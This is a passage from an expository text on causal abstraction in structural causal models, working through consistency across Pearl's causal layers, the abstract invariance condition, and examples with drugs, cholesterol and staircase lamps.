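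Xia and Bareinboim informally summarize their abstract causal hierarchy theorem as saying that a model that agrees on a lower layer will "almost never" agree on a higher one. The formal theorem is weaker. It implies that for almost all low-level models that have an L3-τ consistent abstraction, some high-level model agrees on the lower layer and disagrees on the higher one. So agreement on the lower layer doesn't guarantee agreement on the higher one, but a particular high-level model may still agree on both, as the model with wealth does.

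### Abstracting in several steps

Researchers may simplify a model in stages. Suppose $\tau_1$ maps a low-level model to an intermediate model, and $\tau_2$ maps the intermediate model to a high-level model. If both maps are constructive, so is their composition. Each group of low-level variables in the composition is a union of groups from $\tau_1$, and the composition merges two low-level values whenever $\tau_2$ merges their images under $\tau_1$.

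If each step is consistent at some layer, the whole chain is consistent at that layer too. To see why, take any query in the layer that translates under the composed map. Leaving out the names of the variables and interventions, we have

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{\mathbf{y}_L:\ \tau_2(\tau_1(\mathbf{y}_L))=\mathbf{y}_H} P_L(\mathbf{y}_L)
&=\sum_{\mathbf{y}_M:\ \tau_2(\mathbf{y}_M)=\mathbf{y}_H}\ \sum_{\mathbf{y}_L:\ \tau_1(\mathbf{y}_L)=\mathbf{y}_M} P_L(\mathbf{y}_L)\\
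&=\sum_{\mathbf{y}_M:\ \tau_2(\mathbf{y}_M)=\mathbf{y}_H} P_M(\mathbf{y}_M)\\
&=P_H(\mathbf{y}_H).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line groups the low-level values by the intermediate value they map to. The second line holds because the intermediate model is consistent with the low-level one, and the third because the high-level model is consistent with the intermediate one. Both consistency conditions apply because translating a query never moves it to a higher layer.

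We can split the drug abstraction into two such steps. The first merges the doses into X but keeps wealth, and the second drops wealth. In the intermediate model, the probability that a patient is poorer, goes untreated and recovers is 0.048, and the probability that a patient is wealthy, goes untreated and recovers is 0.018. These add up to the 0.066 we found by summing six low-level probabilities directly.

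When the steps preserve different layers, the argument guarantees only that the whole chain preserves the lower one. Here the first step preserves Layer 2, since the model with wealth correctly predicts the effects of every intervention. The second step, which removes wealth to give the researchers' model, preserves only Layer 1, and so does the whole chain.

Composing two admissible groupings may not give an admissible one. Whether a grouping creates a cycle depends on the arrows in the low-level model, and an intermediate model that agrees with the original only on Layer 1 may have different arrows. Anyone who builds an abstraction in stages should therefore check the final grouping against the original model.

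### What partial agreement is good for

In Xia and Bareinboim's view, a high-level model is an abstraction only for the queries on which it agrees with the low-level model. The question is then which queries we can use the model for, rather than whether it is an abstraction.

Suppose a hospital expects 1,000 new patients like the ones in its records. The researchers' model predicts that 340 will complete the treatment and 290 of them will recover, along with 66 of the others. These forecasts match the low-level model, and the hospital can rely on them to plan staff and beds as long as patients keep making the same choices. If the hospital began reminding poorer patients about their second dose, a larger share of the people completing the treatment would be poorer, and the 85.3% recovery rate would become too high even as a forecast.

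Now the hospital considers supervising every patient through both doses. The researchers' model predicts 853 recoveries, but only 500 patients would recover. Suppose the hospital can afford either this or another treatment known to cure 70% of all patients, but not both. Going by the model, it would choose the drug, and 200 fewer patients would recover. We can therefore use the model for prediction but not for this treatment decision.

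Judging the model by individual queries is more precise than judging it by whole layers. The model fails Layer 2 as a whole, but it correctly predicts that if the hospital withdrew the drug, 100 of the 1,000 patients would recover, down from 356. This prediction is correct because, without both doses, recovery depends only on U_Y, so the missing common cause makes no difference.

We used the low-level model to check which answers were right, but researchers rarely have that model in full. Nobody could tell from records of X and Y alone that the high-level model is right about withdrawing the drug and wrong about requiring it. Still, researchers can sometimes test a single query without knowing the rest of the low-level model. If a trial gave both doses to a random sample of patients, about 50% would recover, which is enough to reject the high-level model's 85.3%.

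## When does a consistent high-level model exist?

In the two-dose example, the map was workable, but the researchers chose a poor model for it. Another model with the same two variables, treatment and recovery, gives the right effect of treatment. For some other maps, every possible high-level model gets at least one query wrong. Whether a consistent model exists depends on the low-level model, the map τ, and the layer that has to match.

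At Layer 1, a consistent model always exists. Pushing the low-level observational distribution through τ gives a joint distribution over the high-level variables, and for any joint distribution there is an SCM that generates it. The simplest one has a single background factor whose value is a list with one entry for each high-level variable, drawn from the joint distribution. Each variable copies its own entry from the list.

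This model is L1-τ consistent however badly we have grouped the values. It is useless for predicting the effects of interventions, because none of its variables affects any other. So the existence of a model that fits the observational data is no evidence that the grouping makes causal sense.

### Cholesterol and heart disease

At Layer 2, a grouping can rule out every high-level model. Xia and Bareinboim show this with an example inspired by the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. X is 1 for a person with a poor diet, and Y is 1 for a person with heart disease. Between them are two forms of cholesterol, each either high (1) or low (0). LDL raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL protects against it:

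$$\begin{aligned}
X &\leftarrow U_X\\
HDL &\leftarrow X\oplus U_{C1}\\
LDL &\leftarrow X\oplus U_{C2}\\
Y &\leftarrow (LDL\wedge\neg HDL)\oplus U_Y
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ¬ means "not". The background factors are independent. U_X is 1 with probability 0.5, and each of the other three is 1 with probability 0.1. A person with high LDL and low HDL therefore has a 90% risk of heart disease, and everyone else has a 10% risk.

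| HDL | LDL | P(Y = 1) if we set these values | HDL + LDL | LDL − HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

A data scientist groups the two forms into one variable, total cholesterol (TC), which is their sum. The second and third rows of the table both have TC = 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(HDL = 0, LDL = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(HDL = 1, LDL = 0)) have the same high-level counterpart, P(Y = 1 | do(TC = 1)). Consistency requires this probability to equal both 0.9 and 0.1, so no high-level model can be L2-τ consistent.

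The problem would not be detectable from observational data on total cholesterol. People with a total of 1 divide equally between the two combinations, so half of them have heart disease, compared with 10% of everyone else. A model in which diet affects total cholesterol, which in turn affects heart disease, can reproduce all these figures.

That model also gets many interventions right. It correctly predicts that 17.2% of people would have heart disease whichever diet everybody followed. A poor diet tends to raise both forms of cholesterol, so diet makes no difference on average. The model also correctly predicts the effect of setting total cholesterol to 0 or 2. It fails only for interventions that set the total to 1, where it predicts a 50% risk and the true risk is 90% or 10%. Xia and Bareinboim note that real studies of total cholesterol often conflict, which they take as a sign that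 the abstraction is invalid.

The example gives a necessary condition for Layer 2. If τ merges two low-level interventions, they must produce the same distribution of high-level outcomes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a condition of this kind from Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues, called behavioural causal consistency. It requires all low-level states with the same high-level label to have the same effect on behaviour when we set them by intervention. The paper rightly calls this kind of agreement a prerequisite for interventional validity, since it is not sufficient for L2-τ consistency.

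### Equal effects are not enough

Suppose there are two drugs for a disease and two equally common kinds of patient. A background factor U, a fair coin, determines the kind. Drug $x_1$ cures only patients with U = 1, and drug $x_2$ cures only patients with U = 0:

$$Y_{x_1}=U,\qquad Y_{x_2}=1-U.$$

Doctors can tell the two kinds apart and always prescribe the drug that works, so X = $x_1$ exactly when U = 1.

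If a trial gave everyone the first drug, half the patients would recover. The same is true of the second drug. Because the recovery rates are equal, merging the two interventions into a single value, "treated", seems harmless.

But in the hospital's records, every patient recovers. Once we merge the drugs, every patient in the records is also treated, so do(X = treated) sets X to the value it already has. Such an intervention changes nothing in an SCM, so in any high-level model that matches the records, everybody recovers under do(X = treated). In the low-level model, half recover. No SCM can match both the records and this interventional result. L2-τ consistency requires both because Layer 2 includes the empty intervention, so no high-level model is L2-τ consistent.

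The same conflict arises between two genuine interventions, so it does not depend on Layer 2 including observation. Add a third variable W, such as the colour of the waiting room, which affects neither the prescription nor recovery. Everybody recovers under do(W = blue), since doctors still choose the drug, but half recover under do(W = blue, X = $x_1$). After the merger, the high-level model would have to assign the same recovery rate to both interventions.

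A general inequality explains what goes wrong. In any SCM,

$$P(X=x,\ Y=y)\le P(Y_x=y),$$

because everyone who has X = x and Y = y without an intervention still has Y = y under do(X = x). Each drug satisfies the inequality on its own: half of all patients take drug $x_1$ and recover, and half would recover if everybody took it. The merger adds the two left-hand sides, giving 1, but leaves the right-hand side at 1/2.

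If a model contains only a cause X and an effect Y, an L2-τ consistent abstraction exists exactly when merged interventions have equal effects and this inequality holds for every pair of high-level values. To build one, let a background factor choose a patient's actual X and Y with the probabilities in the records. For every other value x′ of X, draw the patient's outcome under do(X = x′) from the probability that remains,

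$$\frac{P(Y_{x'}=y)-P(X=x',\ Y=y)}{1-P(X=x')}.$$

The inequality ensures that none of these probabilities is negative. Averaging over all patients then gives the required effect of each intervention.

If doctors chose between the two drugs by tossing a coin, half the patients in the records would recover, and a high-level model could match all the interventional distributions (Layer 2). It still could not match the counterfactual distributions (Layer 3).

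### The abstract invariance condition

In the two-drug model, half of all patients would recover with drug $x_1$ but not with drug $x_2$. After the merger, this Layer 3 query becomes a contradiction, so its probability is zero. The same happened to the query about the first dose alone in the two-dose example.

The same happens whenever two merged values have different high-level effects for a positive share of individuals, even if the effects balance out across the population. Layer 3 consistency therefore requires merged values to have the same high-level effects for each individual.

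Xia and Bareinboim call this requirement the abstract invariance condition (AIC). Let $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ be any two low-level settings that τ maps to the same high-level setting. For each low-level variable V, let $\mathbf{pa}_V^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{pa}_V^{(2)}$ be the values of its parents in those two settings. The low-level model satisfies the AIC if, for all such pairs, every setting **u** of the background factors and every group $\mathbf{C}_i$,

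$$\tau_i\Big(\big(f_V(\mathbf{pa}_V^{(1)},\mathbf{u}_V)\big)_{V\in\mathbf{C}_i}\Big)=\tau_i\Big(\big(f_V(\mathbf{pa}_V^{(2)},\mathbf{u}_V)\big)_{V\in\mathbf{C}_i}\Big).$$

Here $f_V$ is the function that computes V, $\mathbf{u}_V$ contains the background factors it uses, and $\tau_i$ is the sub-map for the group. To check the condition, we pick an individual and a group and compute the group's values twice, once with the inputs from $\mathbf{v}_1$ and once with those from $\mathbf{v}_2$. The two low-level results may differ, but $\tau_i$ must map them to the same high-level value.

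The AIC must hold for every setting of the background factors, so equal effects on average are not enough. The two drugs have the same recovery rate, but for a patient with U = 1 the first drug works and the second doesn't, so merging them violates the AIC. Total cholesterol also violates it, because when U_Y = 0, a person with high LDL and low HDL gets heart disease but would not if the levels were reversed.

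For any low-level SCM $\mathcal{M}_L$ and constructive abstraction function τ, a high-level SCM that is fully consistent (L3-τ consistent) with $\mathcal{M}_L$ exists if and only if some SCM $\mathcal{M}'_L$ has the same Layer 3 distributions as $\mathcal{M}_L$ and satisfies the AIC with respect to τ (Proposition 2).

The proposition allows a substitute model because the AIC covers every setting of the background factors, including any with probability zero. Suppose we add a probability-zero type of patient to the two-dose model, one who recovers after the first dose alone. The model now violates the AIC, because merging "first dose only" with "no dose" is wrong for this type. But no probability in any layer has changed, so the same high-level model is still consistent. Removing this type gives the required $\mathcal{M}'_L$.

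The definition also needs care with variables that τ drops. The settings $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ include these variables, so in the two-dose model they may differ only in wealth (R). Since wealth affects who takes the doses, this map fails the AIC if the condition is read literally, even though a consistent high-level model exists. Substituting another low-level model with the same Layer 3 distributions does not help, because wealth must affect the doses in that model too. A similar problem arises inside the treatment group, where the second dose depends on the first.

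Xia and Bareinboim's worked example deals with both problems by replacing wealth and the first dose with the functions that compute them. Each group then depends only on other groups and on background factors. Under this reading, the AIC compares the effects of one group on another, and Proposition 2 gives the right answer for the two-dose model.

### A grouping that works

The cholesterol variables can satisfy the AIC if we group their values differently. Xia and Bareinboim use the difference, Z = LDL − HDL, which merges (HDL = 0, LDL = 0) with (HDL = 1, LDL = 1). In both cases the function for heart disease reduces to Y = U_Y, so whether a given person gets heart disease is the same for either pair of levels.

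We also have to check the other groups. Diet depends on no other variable in the model. Cholesterol depends on diet, but τ merges no values of diet, so there is nothing to compare. The AIC therefore holds, and a fully consistent high-level model exists, with P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.9 and P(Y = 1 | do(Z = z)) = 0.1 for each of the other two values of Z.

An even coarser grouping would also work. Y equals U_Y in three of the four rows of the cholesterol table, so we could merge all three and keep a single yes-or-no variable for high LDL with low HDL. Total cholesterol fails even though it has three values, one more than this variable. Whether a grouping is safe therefore depends on which values we merge, and little on how many remain.

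Neither grouping is a medical recommendation. Xia and Bareinboim point out that the difference works only because their model is so simple, and that continuous cholesterol levels would require choosing the groups more carefully.

### Building the high-level model

When the AIC holds, Algorithm 1 in the paper constructs a consistent high-level model directly. It takes the low-level SCM and the two clusterings as inputs. For the two-dose drug, where X is 1 only if the patient takes both doses, it proceeds as follows:

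| Line | Step | Result for the drug model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the background factors and their distribution | U_RY, U_A, U_B and U_Y, with the same probabilities |
| 2 | Create one variable per group and one value per set of merged values | X and Y, each 0 or 1 |
| 3 | Build τ from the clusterings | (A, B) becomes X, and Y stays as it is |
| 4 | Go through the groups one at a time | First {A, B}, then {Y} |
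| 5 | Compute the group's values from the low-level functions, using any low-level inputs that τ maps to the given high-level inputs, and apply τ | The functions for X and Y below |
| 6 | Collect the new functions | Two functions |
| 7 | Return τ and the high-level model | A complete SCM over X and Y |

Line 5 does most of the work. For the treatment group, we substitute the functions for wealth and the first dose, so that both doses depend only on background factors:

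$$A=U_{RY}\oplus U_A,\qquad B=\big(U_{RY}\wedge(U_{RY}\oplus U_A)\big)\oplus U_B.$$

X is 1 when both of these are 1, which happens with probability 0.34, as in the low-level model.

The function for recovery needs low-level doses as inputs, but the high-level model supplies only X. If X = 1, the doses must be (1, 1). If X = 0, they could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the algorithm may use any of these. All three give Y = U_Y, so the choice makes no difference, and the function is

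$$Y\leftarrow(X\wedge U_{RY})\oplus U_Y.$$

Under do(X = 1), a wealthy patient recovers if U_Y = 0, and a poorer patient recovers if U_Y = 1. This gives P(Y_1 = 1) = 0.5, the correct recovery rate if everybody has to take both doses. The researchers' original model gave 0.853.

The new model has no variable for wealth, but U_RY now appears in the functions for both treatment and recovery, so the hidden common cause is still there. The model therefore also reproduces the records, in which 85.3% of patients who complete the treatment recover. It preserves counterfactuals as well. The share of patients who would recover with both doses but not without them is P(U_RY = 1, U_Y = 0) = 0.45 in both models.

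By Proposition 3, the algorithm's output is L3-τ consistent if its inputs satisfy the AIC. The proof fixes an individual **u** and an intervention on whole groups, then uses induction over the groups in causal order. If all the groups that affect a given group have the right high-level values, the low-level inputs used in line 5 may differ from the actual ones, but τ maps both to the same high-level values. By the AIC, the given group's high-level value is then also right. The two models therefore agree for every individual, and because they have the same individuals with the same probabilities, they agree on every query.

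For total cholesterol, the algorithm would break down at line 5, which needs a pair of low-level values to compute heart disease when TC = 1. High LDL with low HDL gives Y = 1 − U_Y, and the reverse gives Y = U_Y. The algorithm would still return a model, but the predicted risk under do(TC = 1) would be 90% or 10%, depending on which pair was arbitrarily chosen.

### Choosing groups without knowing the functions

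Checking the AIC requires the low-level functions, and researchers rarely know them. In the diet study, for example, merging meals with equal calories seems reasonable. But Xia and Bareinboim consider an extreme case in which BMI depends only on protein:

$$B\leftarrow P+U_B.$$

A meal of only 20 grams of protein and a meal of only 20 grams of carbohydrate each have 80 calories. τ maps both meals to the same value, but the same customer's BMI would be 20 points higher after the protein meal.

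Proposition 5 generalises this. For a given grouping of the variables, the AIC is guaranteed to hold if and only if no two joint values of any group are merged. If nothing is merged, there are no different inputs to compare. If a clustering merges even two values, there is a low-level model in which some other group responds differently to them, and we cannot rule that model out without further information.

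We can change the variables while keeping every value separate. For example, we can merge the nutrients into one variable if each combination of carbohydrate, fat and protein has its own value. We can also rename the values in any way that lets us recover the originals. Xia and Bareinboim use this freedom to train a neural network that re-encodes images in a more convenient form. The training penalises errors in reconstructing the original image, which discourages the network from giving two images the same code.

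The guarantee in Proposition 5 has to hold for every possible low-level model, so partial knowledge of the model can justify a coarser grouping of values. Knowing the direction of causation is sometimes enough. If BMI affects nothing else in the model, we can merge its values however we like, because no other function uses them. If researchers know that rotating an image has no effect on anything downstream, they can merge all its rotations.

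In their simulated nutrition study, Xia and Bareinboim wrote the functions themselves, and these make a very coarse grouping safe. The simulated dishes produce meals of either 864 to 972 calories or 1,080 to 1,188 calories. The nutrients affect BMI only through the meal's calories. For most customers, a meal brings BMI to 25 if it has at least 1,080 calories, and for a quarter of them the threshold is 972. For one customer in ten, the effect is reversed, so that low-calorie meals bring BMI to 25 and high-calorie meals do not. Since no dish falls between the two thresholds, all the low-calorie meals have the same high-level effect on any given customer, and so do all the high-calorie ones. (Ties at the exact boundaries have probability zero.)

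This grouping is safe only while BMI is also coarse. If we recorded exact BMI but kept just two calorie levels, a 900-calorie meal and a 950-calorie meal would fall in the same level but give the same customer BMIs about 1.4 points apart. Refining the values of one variable can therefore make a valid abstraction invalid. This contradicts Xia and Bareinboim's lemma that refining a safe clustering always leaves it safe. The lemma's proof reverses an implication. Proposition 5 holds without the lemma, because its safe clustering separates the values of every group at once.

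In practice, then, most studies that merge values have to assume the AIC. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* warns that this assumption is likely to be false when researchers compress data without considering the AIC, which fails if any discarded information matters downstream. Xia and Bareinboim note that studies that don't need Layer 3 consistency can relax the condition. Their later work drops it by treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among low-level ones.

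## How can a model get every intervention right and counterfactuals wrong?

Layer 2 gives the distributions of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, but not which values of the two occur together in the same person. The people who would recover without a drug might also recover with it, or they might be the ones it harms. Probability theorists call each way of pairing two distributions a coupling. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes the step from Layer 2 to Layer 3 as a step from separate interventional distributions to a coupling between them.

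A high-level model can get both distributions right and the coupling wrong. Sometimes a better model with the same variables would fix the error, and sometimes no model can, because of how the abstraction map τ merges values. The three examples below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results.

### A lamp with a hidden switch

Staircase lights often have one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and moving either one turns the lamp on or off. Let X be the bottom switch, Y the lamp, and U the top switch, which nobody downstairs can see. Each switch is up (1) or down (0) with equal probability, independently of the other. The lamp is on (Y = 1) when exactly one switch is up, so Y = X ⊕ U.

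In another model, the bottom switch is disconnected, so Y = U. Both models have the same variables and values, so τ is the identity map.

| X | U | Probability | Y, connected | (Y_0, Y_1), connected | Y, disconnected | (Y_0, Y_1), disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
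| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |

On Layer 1, each combination of switch and lamp has probability 1/4 in both models. On Layer 2, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 under both do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), and X is still 0 or 1 with equal probability after an intervention on the lamp. The models therefore agree on every observational and interventional distribution.

The two models disagree on Layer 3. The probability that the lamp would be off with the switch down and on with it up, P(Y_0 = 0, Y_1 = 1), is 1/2 if the switch is connected and 0 if it is not. Suppose the switch is up and the lamp is on. If the switch had been down, the lamp would certainly have been off in the model where the switch is connected, and certainly on in the other. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* constructs a similar pair of models, in which the probability that a cause was necessary for its effect is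 1 in one and 0 in the other.

Anyone in the house could answer the question by moving the bottom switch and watching the lamp, because the top switch stays where it is meanwhile. A Layer 2 experiment is more like visiting a thousand houses, setting the bottom switch in each, and looking at the lamp once. About half the lamps would be on whether or not the switches were connected.

The same thing can happen with any number of values. In *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025), X and Y each have n values. One model picks at random a function that gives the same Y for every X, and the other picks at random a function that gives a different Y for each X. In both models, every value of Y has probability 1/n whatever X is. But changing X would never change Y in the first model and would always change it in the second. With n = 2, these are the disconnected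 and connected lamps.

Models can also lie between the two extremes. If a share s of the houses have a connected switch, P(Y_0 = 0, Y_1 = 1) is s/2, while Layers 1 and 2 are the same for every s. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes such families of models for a binary cause and effect with no hidden common cause. The models in each family differ in a single parameter, which affects only their counterfactuals.

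Xia and Bareinboim give an example in which τ merges two variables. A hidden fair coin determines whether an alarm rings or stays silent when there is an earthquake or smoke from a fire. When there is neither, the same coin flip makes the alarm do the opposite. The high-level model merges earthquake and fire into one variable, "disaster", and uses two separate fair coins, one for when there is a disaster and one for when there isn't. The alarm rings half the time under every intervention in both models.

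Suppose the alarm rang during a fire. In the low-level model, it would certainly have been silent without the fire. In the high-level model, it would still have rung with probability 0.5, because the coin for "no disaster" is independent of the one that made it ring.

### A drug that harms nobody, or one patient in twenty

The two-dose drug behaves like one kind of lamp for poorer patients and the other kind for wealthy patients. Without the full treatment, a patient recovers if U_Y = 1. The full treatment makes no difference to poorer patients, but it always reverses the outcome for wealthy ones, so it helps the 90% of them who would not have recovered and harms the 10% who would have.

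Overall, 45% of patients never recover, the treatment helps 45% and harms 5%, and the remaining 5% recover with or without it. We can build a high-level model in which the treatment harms nobody and every interventional probability is still correct.

Suppose the treatment helps one patient, with response type (0, 1), and harms another, with type (1, 0). If we swap their untreated outcomes, the types become (1, 1) and (0, 0), so one patient recovers either way and the other never recovers. The number of recoveries with treatment stays the same, and so does the number without it. If the two patients were both treated or both untreated, the records stay the same too.

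Repeating this exchange until no harmed patients remain gives the high-level column:

| Actual treatment | Response type | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Never recovers (0, 0) | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| X = 1 | Helped (0, 1) | 0.288 | 0.256 |
| X = 1 | Harmed (1, 0) | 0.032 | 0 |
| X = 1 | Recovers either way (1, 1) | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| X = 0 | Never recovers (0, 0) | 0.432 | 0.450 |
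| X = 0 | Helped (0, 1) | 0.162 | 0.144 |
| X = 0 | Harmed (1, 0) | 0.018 | 0 |
| X = 0 | Recovers either way (1, 1) | 0.048 | 0.066 |

To turn the last column into an SCM, let a single background factor pick a row with the probability shown. X copies the treatment in that row, and Y is the outcome that the response type gives for X. The observational and interventional probabilities then agree:

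| Query | Rows to add | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | Treated: helped, either way | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | Treated: never, harmed | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | Untreated: harmed, either way | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | Untreated: never, helped | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| P(Y_1 = 1) | Everybody: helped, either way | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| P(Y_0 = 1) | Everybody: harmed, either way | 0.100 | 0.100 |
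| P(X = 1) under do(Y = 0) or do(Y = 1) | Everybody treated | 0.340 | 0.340 |

The low-level value of P(Y_0 = 1) is 0.1 for all three dose assignments that count as X = 0, so every translatable intervention matches. The high-level model is L2-τ consistent. Many of its counterfactual probabilities are wrong:

| Counterfactual question | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|
| What share of patients does the treatment harm? | 5% | 0% |
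| What share does it help? | 45% | 40% |
| Of treated patients who recovered, how many needed the treatment? | 99% | 88% |
| Of treated patients who did not recover, how many would have recovered without it? | 64% | 0% |
| Of untreated patients who did not recover, how many would have recovered with it? | 27% | 24% |

The high-level model's largest error concerns the treated patients who did not recover, who are only 5% of all patients. The treatment caused most of their failures to recover, but in the high-level model it caused none.

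### How far interventions narrow the answer

Agreement on Layer 2 does put limits on these errors. Tian and Pearl prove that the interventional probabilities confine the share of patients whom a treatment helps to

$$\max\big[0,\ P(Y_1=1)-P(Y_0=1)\big]\ \le\ P(Y_0=0,\,Y_1=1)\ \le\ \min\big[P(Y_1=1),\ P(Y_0=0)\big].$$

The upper limit holds because everyone the treatment helps recovers with it and does not recover without it. The lower limit holds because the average benefit is the share the treatment helps minus the share it harms, so the share it helps is at least the average benefit. For the two-dose drug, the limits are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5, the same as for the single-dose drug in the first section.

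Adding the records does not narrow the interval here either. The limits are sharp: some model attains each one. The low-level model's value is 0.45, in the middle of the interval, and the high-level model's value is the lower limit.

In other cases, the records help a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 who did not. The manufacturer concludes that the drug is only slightly dangerous. In the records, half the patients chose the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

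According to the trial, 14 per 1,000 people in the whole population would die without the drug. Half the population avoided the drug, and 28 per 1,000 of them died, which is 14 per 1,000 of the whole population. Those deaths account for all the deaths that would happen without the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and the probability that it killed Mr A is 100%. The trial alone would suggest 12.5%, because 16 per 1,000 people given the drug died, and 14 of those 16 deaths would have happened without it.

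Any high-level model that matched both the trial and the records would also have to give 100%. Layer 2 consistency therefore guarantees some Layer 3 answers, including this one and the recovery rate that treated patients would have had without treatment. For the two-dose drug, 10% of all patients would recover without it, and 6.6% of all patients are untreated and do recover. The remaining 3.4% must be treated patients, who make up 34% of all patients, so 10% of treated patients would have recovered without the drug. Both models give this figure.

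*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) is about which counterfactual probabilities we can compute, in general, from the complete set of interventional distributions. These distributions don't determine the share of failed treatments in which the drug caused the harm. For the two-dose drug, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 68%, even given the records and the results of every possible experiment.

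### Two drugs under one name

In the lamp and two-dose examples, the errors come from the choice of high-level model, not from the map, and we can correct them without changing the variables or their values. For the lamp, an exact copy of the low-level model is consistent on all three layers. For the two-dose drug, the function Y ← (X ∧ U_RY) ⊕ U_Y from the previous section gives the right counterfactuals.

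The map itself can also cause this failure. Suppose again that drug $x_1$ cures only patients with U = 1, drug $x_2$ cures only patients with U = 0, and U is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This time the doctors can't tell the patients apart and toss a coin to choose the drug.

| U | X | Y | Y under x_1 | Y under x_2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x_1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | x_2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
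| 1 | x_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Let τ merge the two drugs into a single value c, "treated". In the records, half the patients recover, and half would also recover if everybody took $x_1$ or if everybody took $x_2$. A high-level model in which X is always c and Y equals a fair coin flip matches all three rates. It is L2-τ consistent, with P(Y_c = 1) = 1/2.

No patient would recover with both drugs, so

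$$P(Y_{x_1}=1,\ Y_{x_2}=1)=0.$$

Both interventions translate to do(X = c), so the high-level counterpart is P(Y_c = 1, Y_c = 1), which equals P(Y_c = 1). Layer 3 consistency requires this probability to be 0, while Layer 2 consistency requires it to be 1/2, so no high-level model can satisfy both.

X having only one high-level value here does not cause the conflict. If we added a third option, no drug, under which nobody recovers, the high-level model would show treatment raising the recovery rate from 0 to 50%, but the contradiction about the merged drugs would remain.

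Merging the drugs also hides that $x_2$ would have worked for a patient who took $x_1$ and did not recover, since U must be 0 for that patient. In the high-level model, "treatment" has failed and there is no other drug to consider. Because the map violates the abstract invariance condition, the only remedy is to keep the two drugs separate.

The conflict would appear on Layer 2 if the models included a variable that recorded U, such as a genetic test result G. The probability that a patient has G = 1 and recovers is 1/2 if everybody takes $x_1$ and 0 if everybody takes $x_2$. After the merger, these two interventional probabilities would have to be equal. Similarly, an inspector who could see the top switch could tell a connected lamp from a disconnected one. Whether an error counts as interventional or only counterfactual therefore depends partly on which variables the models include.

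### When the gap closes

For a two-valued treatment and outcome, Tian and Pearl's formula gives an interval for the share helped. Its width is the smallest of four probabilities: recovering with treatment, not recovering with it, recovering without it, and not recovering without it. Layer 2 therefore determines the coupling only when one of these probabilities is 0. For the two-dose drug, the smallest is 0.1. For the lamp, all four are 1/2, so the interval is as wide as it can be.

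The gap closes when one of the four probabilities is zero, so at least one of the two interventions has a certain outcome. For example, if nobody recovers without treatment, the treatment helps everybody who recovers with it and harms nobody. Mr A's case is similar, because for everybody who chose the drug, the outcome without it was certain.

Interventional distributions determine the counterfactuals if setting the inputs leaves no randomness in the output. Each intervention then gives every individual the same outcome, so there is only one way to match outcomes across interventions. Having no extra noise in the model isn't enough. The disconnected lamp copies U exactly, but U is still random after X is set, so the interventional distributions don't determine the coupling.

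Even if a detailed description has no randomness, a simplified version of it may have to include some. In an example from *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and Y always equals X. If we record only whether X is greater than 40, Y could be any of 60 numbers when it is and any of 40 when it isn't.

Another way to close the gap is to assume that the treatment never harms anybody, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The share of patients it helps then equals the average benefit. If the treatment and the outcome each have two values, the treatment comes first, and both models satisfy monotonicity, then models that agree on the records and the interventions also agree on the number of patients of each response type in each treatment group. They therefore agree on every counterfactual about treatment and outcome.

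The assumption has to hold in both the low-level and high-level models. In the two-dose example, their counterfactuals differ because only the high-level model satisfies it.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never harms anybody. If the assumption holds, the overall recovery rate in the records must lie between the rate when nobody takes the treatment and the rate when everybody does. For the two-dose drug, the overall rate is 35.6%, which is between 10% and 50%. The drug's data also pass the rest of Tian and Pearl's test, even though the drug harms one patient in twenty. Tian and Pearl prove that some monotonic model fits any data that pass the full test, and the high-level model with no harmed patients is one such model here.

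### Does an abstraction need to preserve Layer 3?

Some statisticians think we should not require agreement on the coupling. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) credits Philip Dawid with the objection that any claim about how an individual's noise under one intervention relates to their noise under another is "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable", because we can never observe both. The review's methods for learning which variables cause which do not need such claims. A modeller could reasonably conclude that a high-level model does not need to preserve them either.

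The coupling is irrelevant to many decisions. If a health service wants as many recoveries as possible, it needs to know that 500 of every 1,000 patients would recover with the full treatment and 100 without it. It makes the same decision whether the drug helps 450 and harms 50, or helps 400 and harms nobody. Xia and Bareinboim similarly think it would be premature to reject the high-level model of their alarm if the model's user only wants interventional answers.

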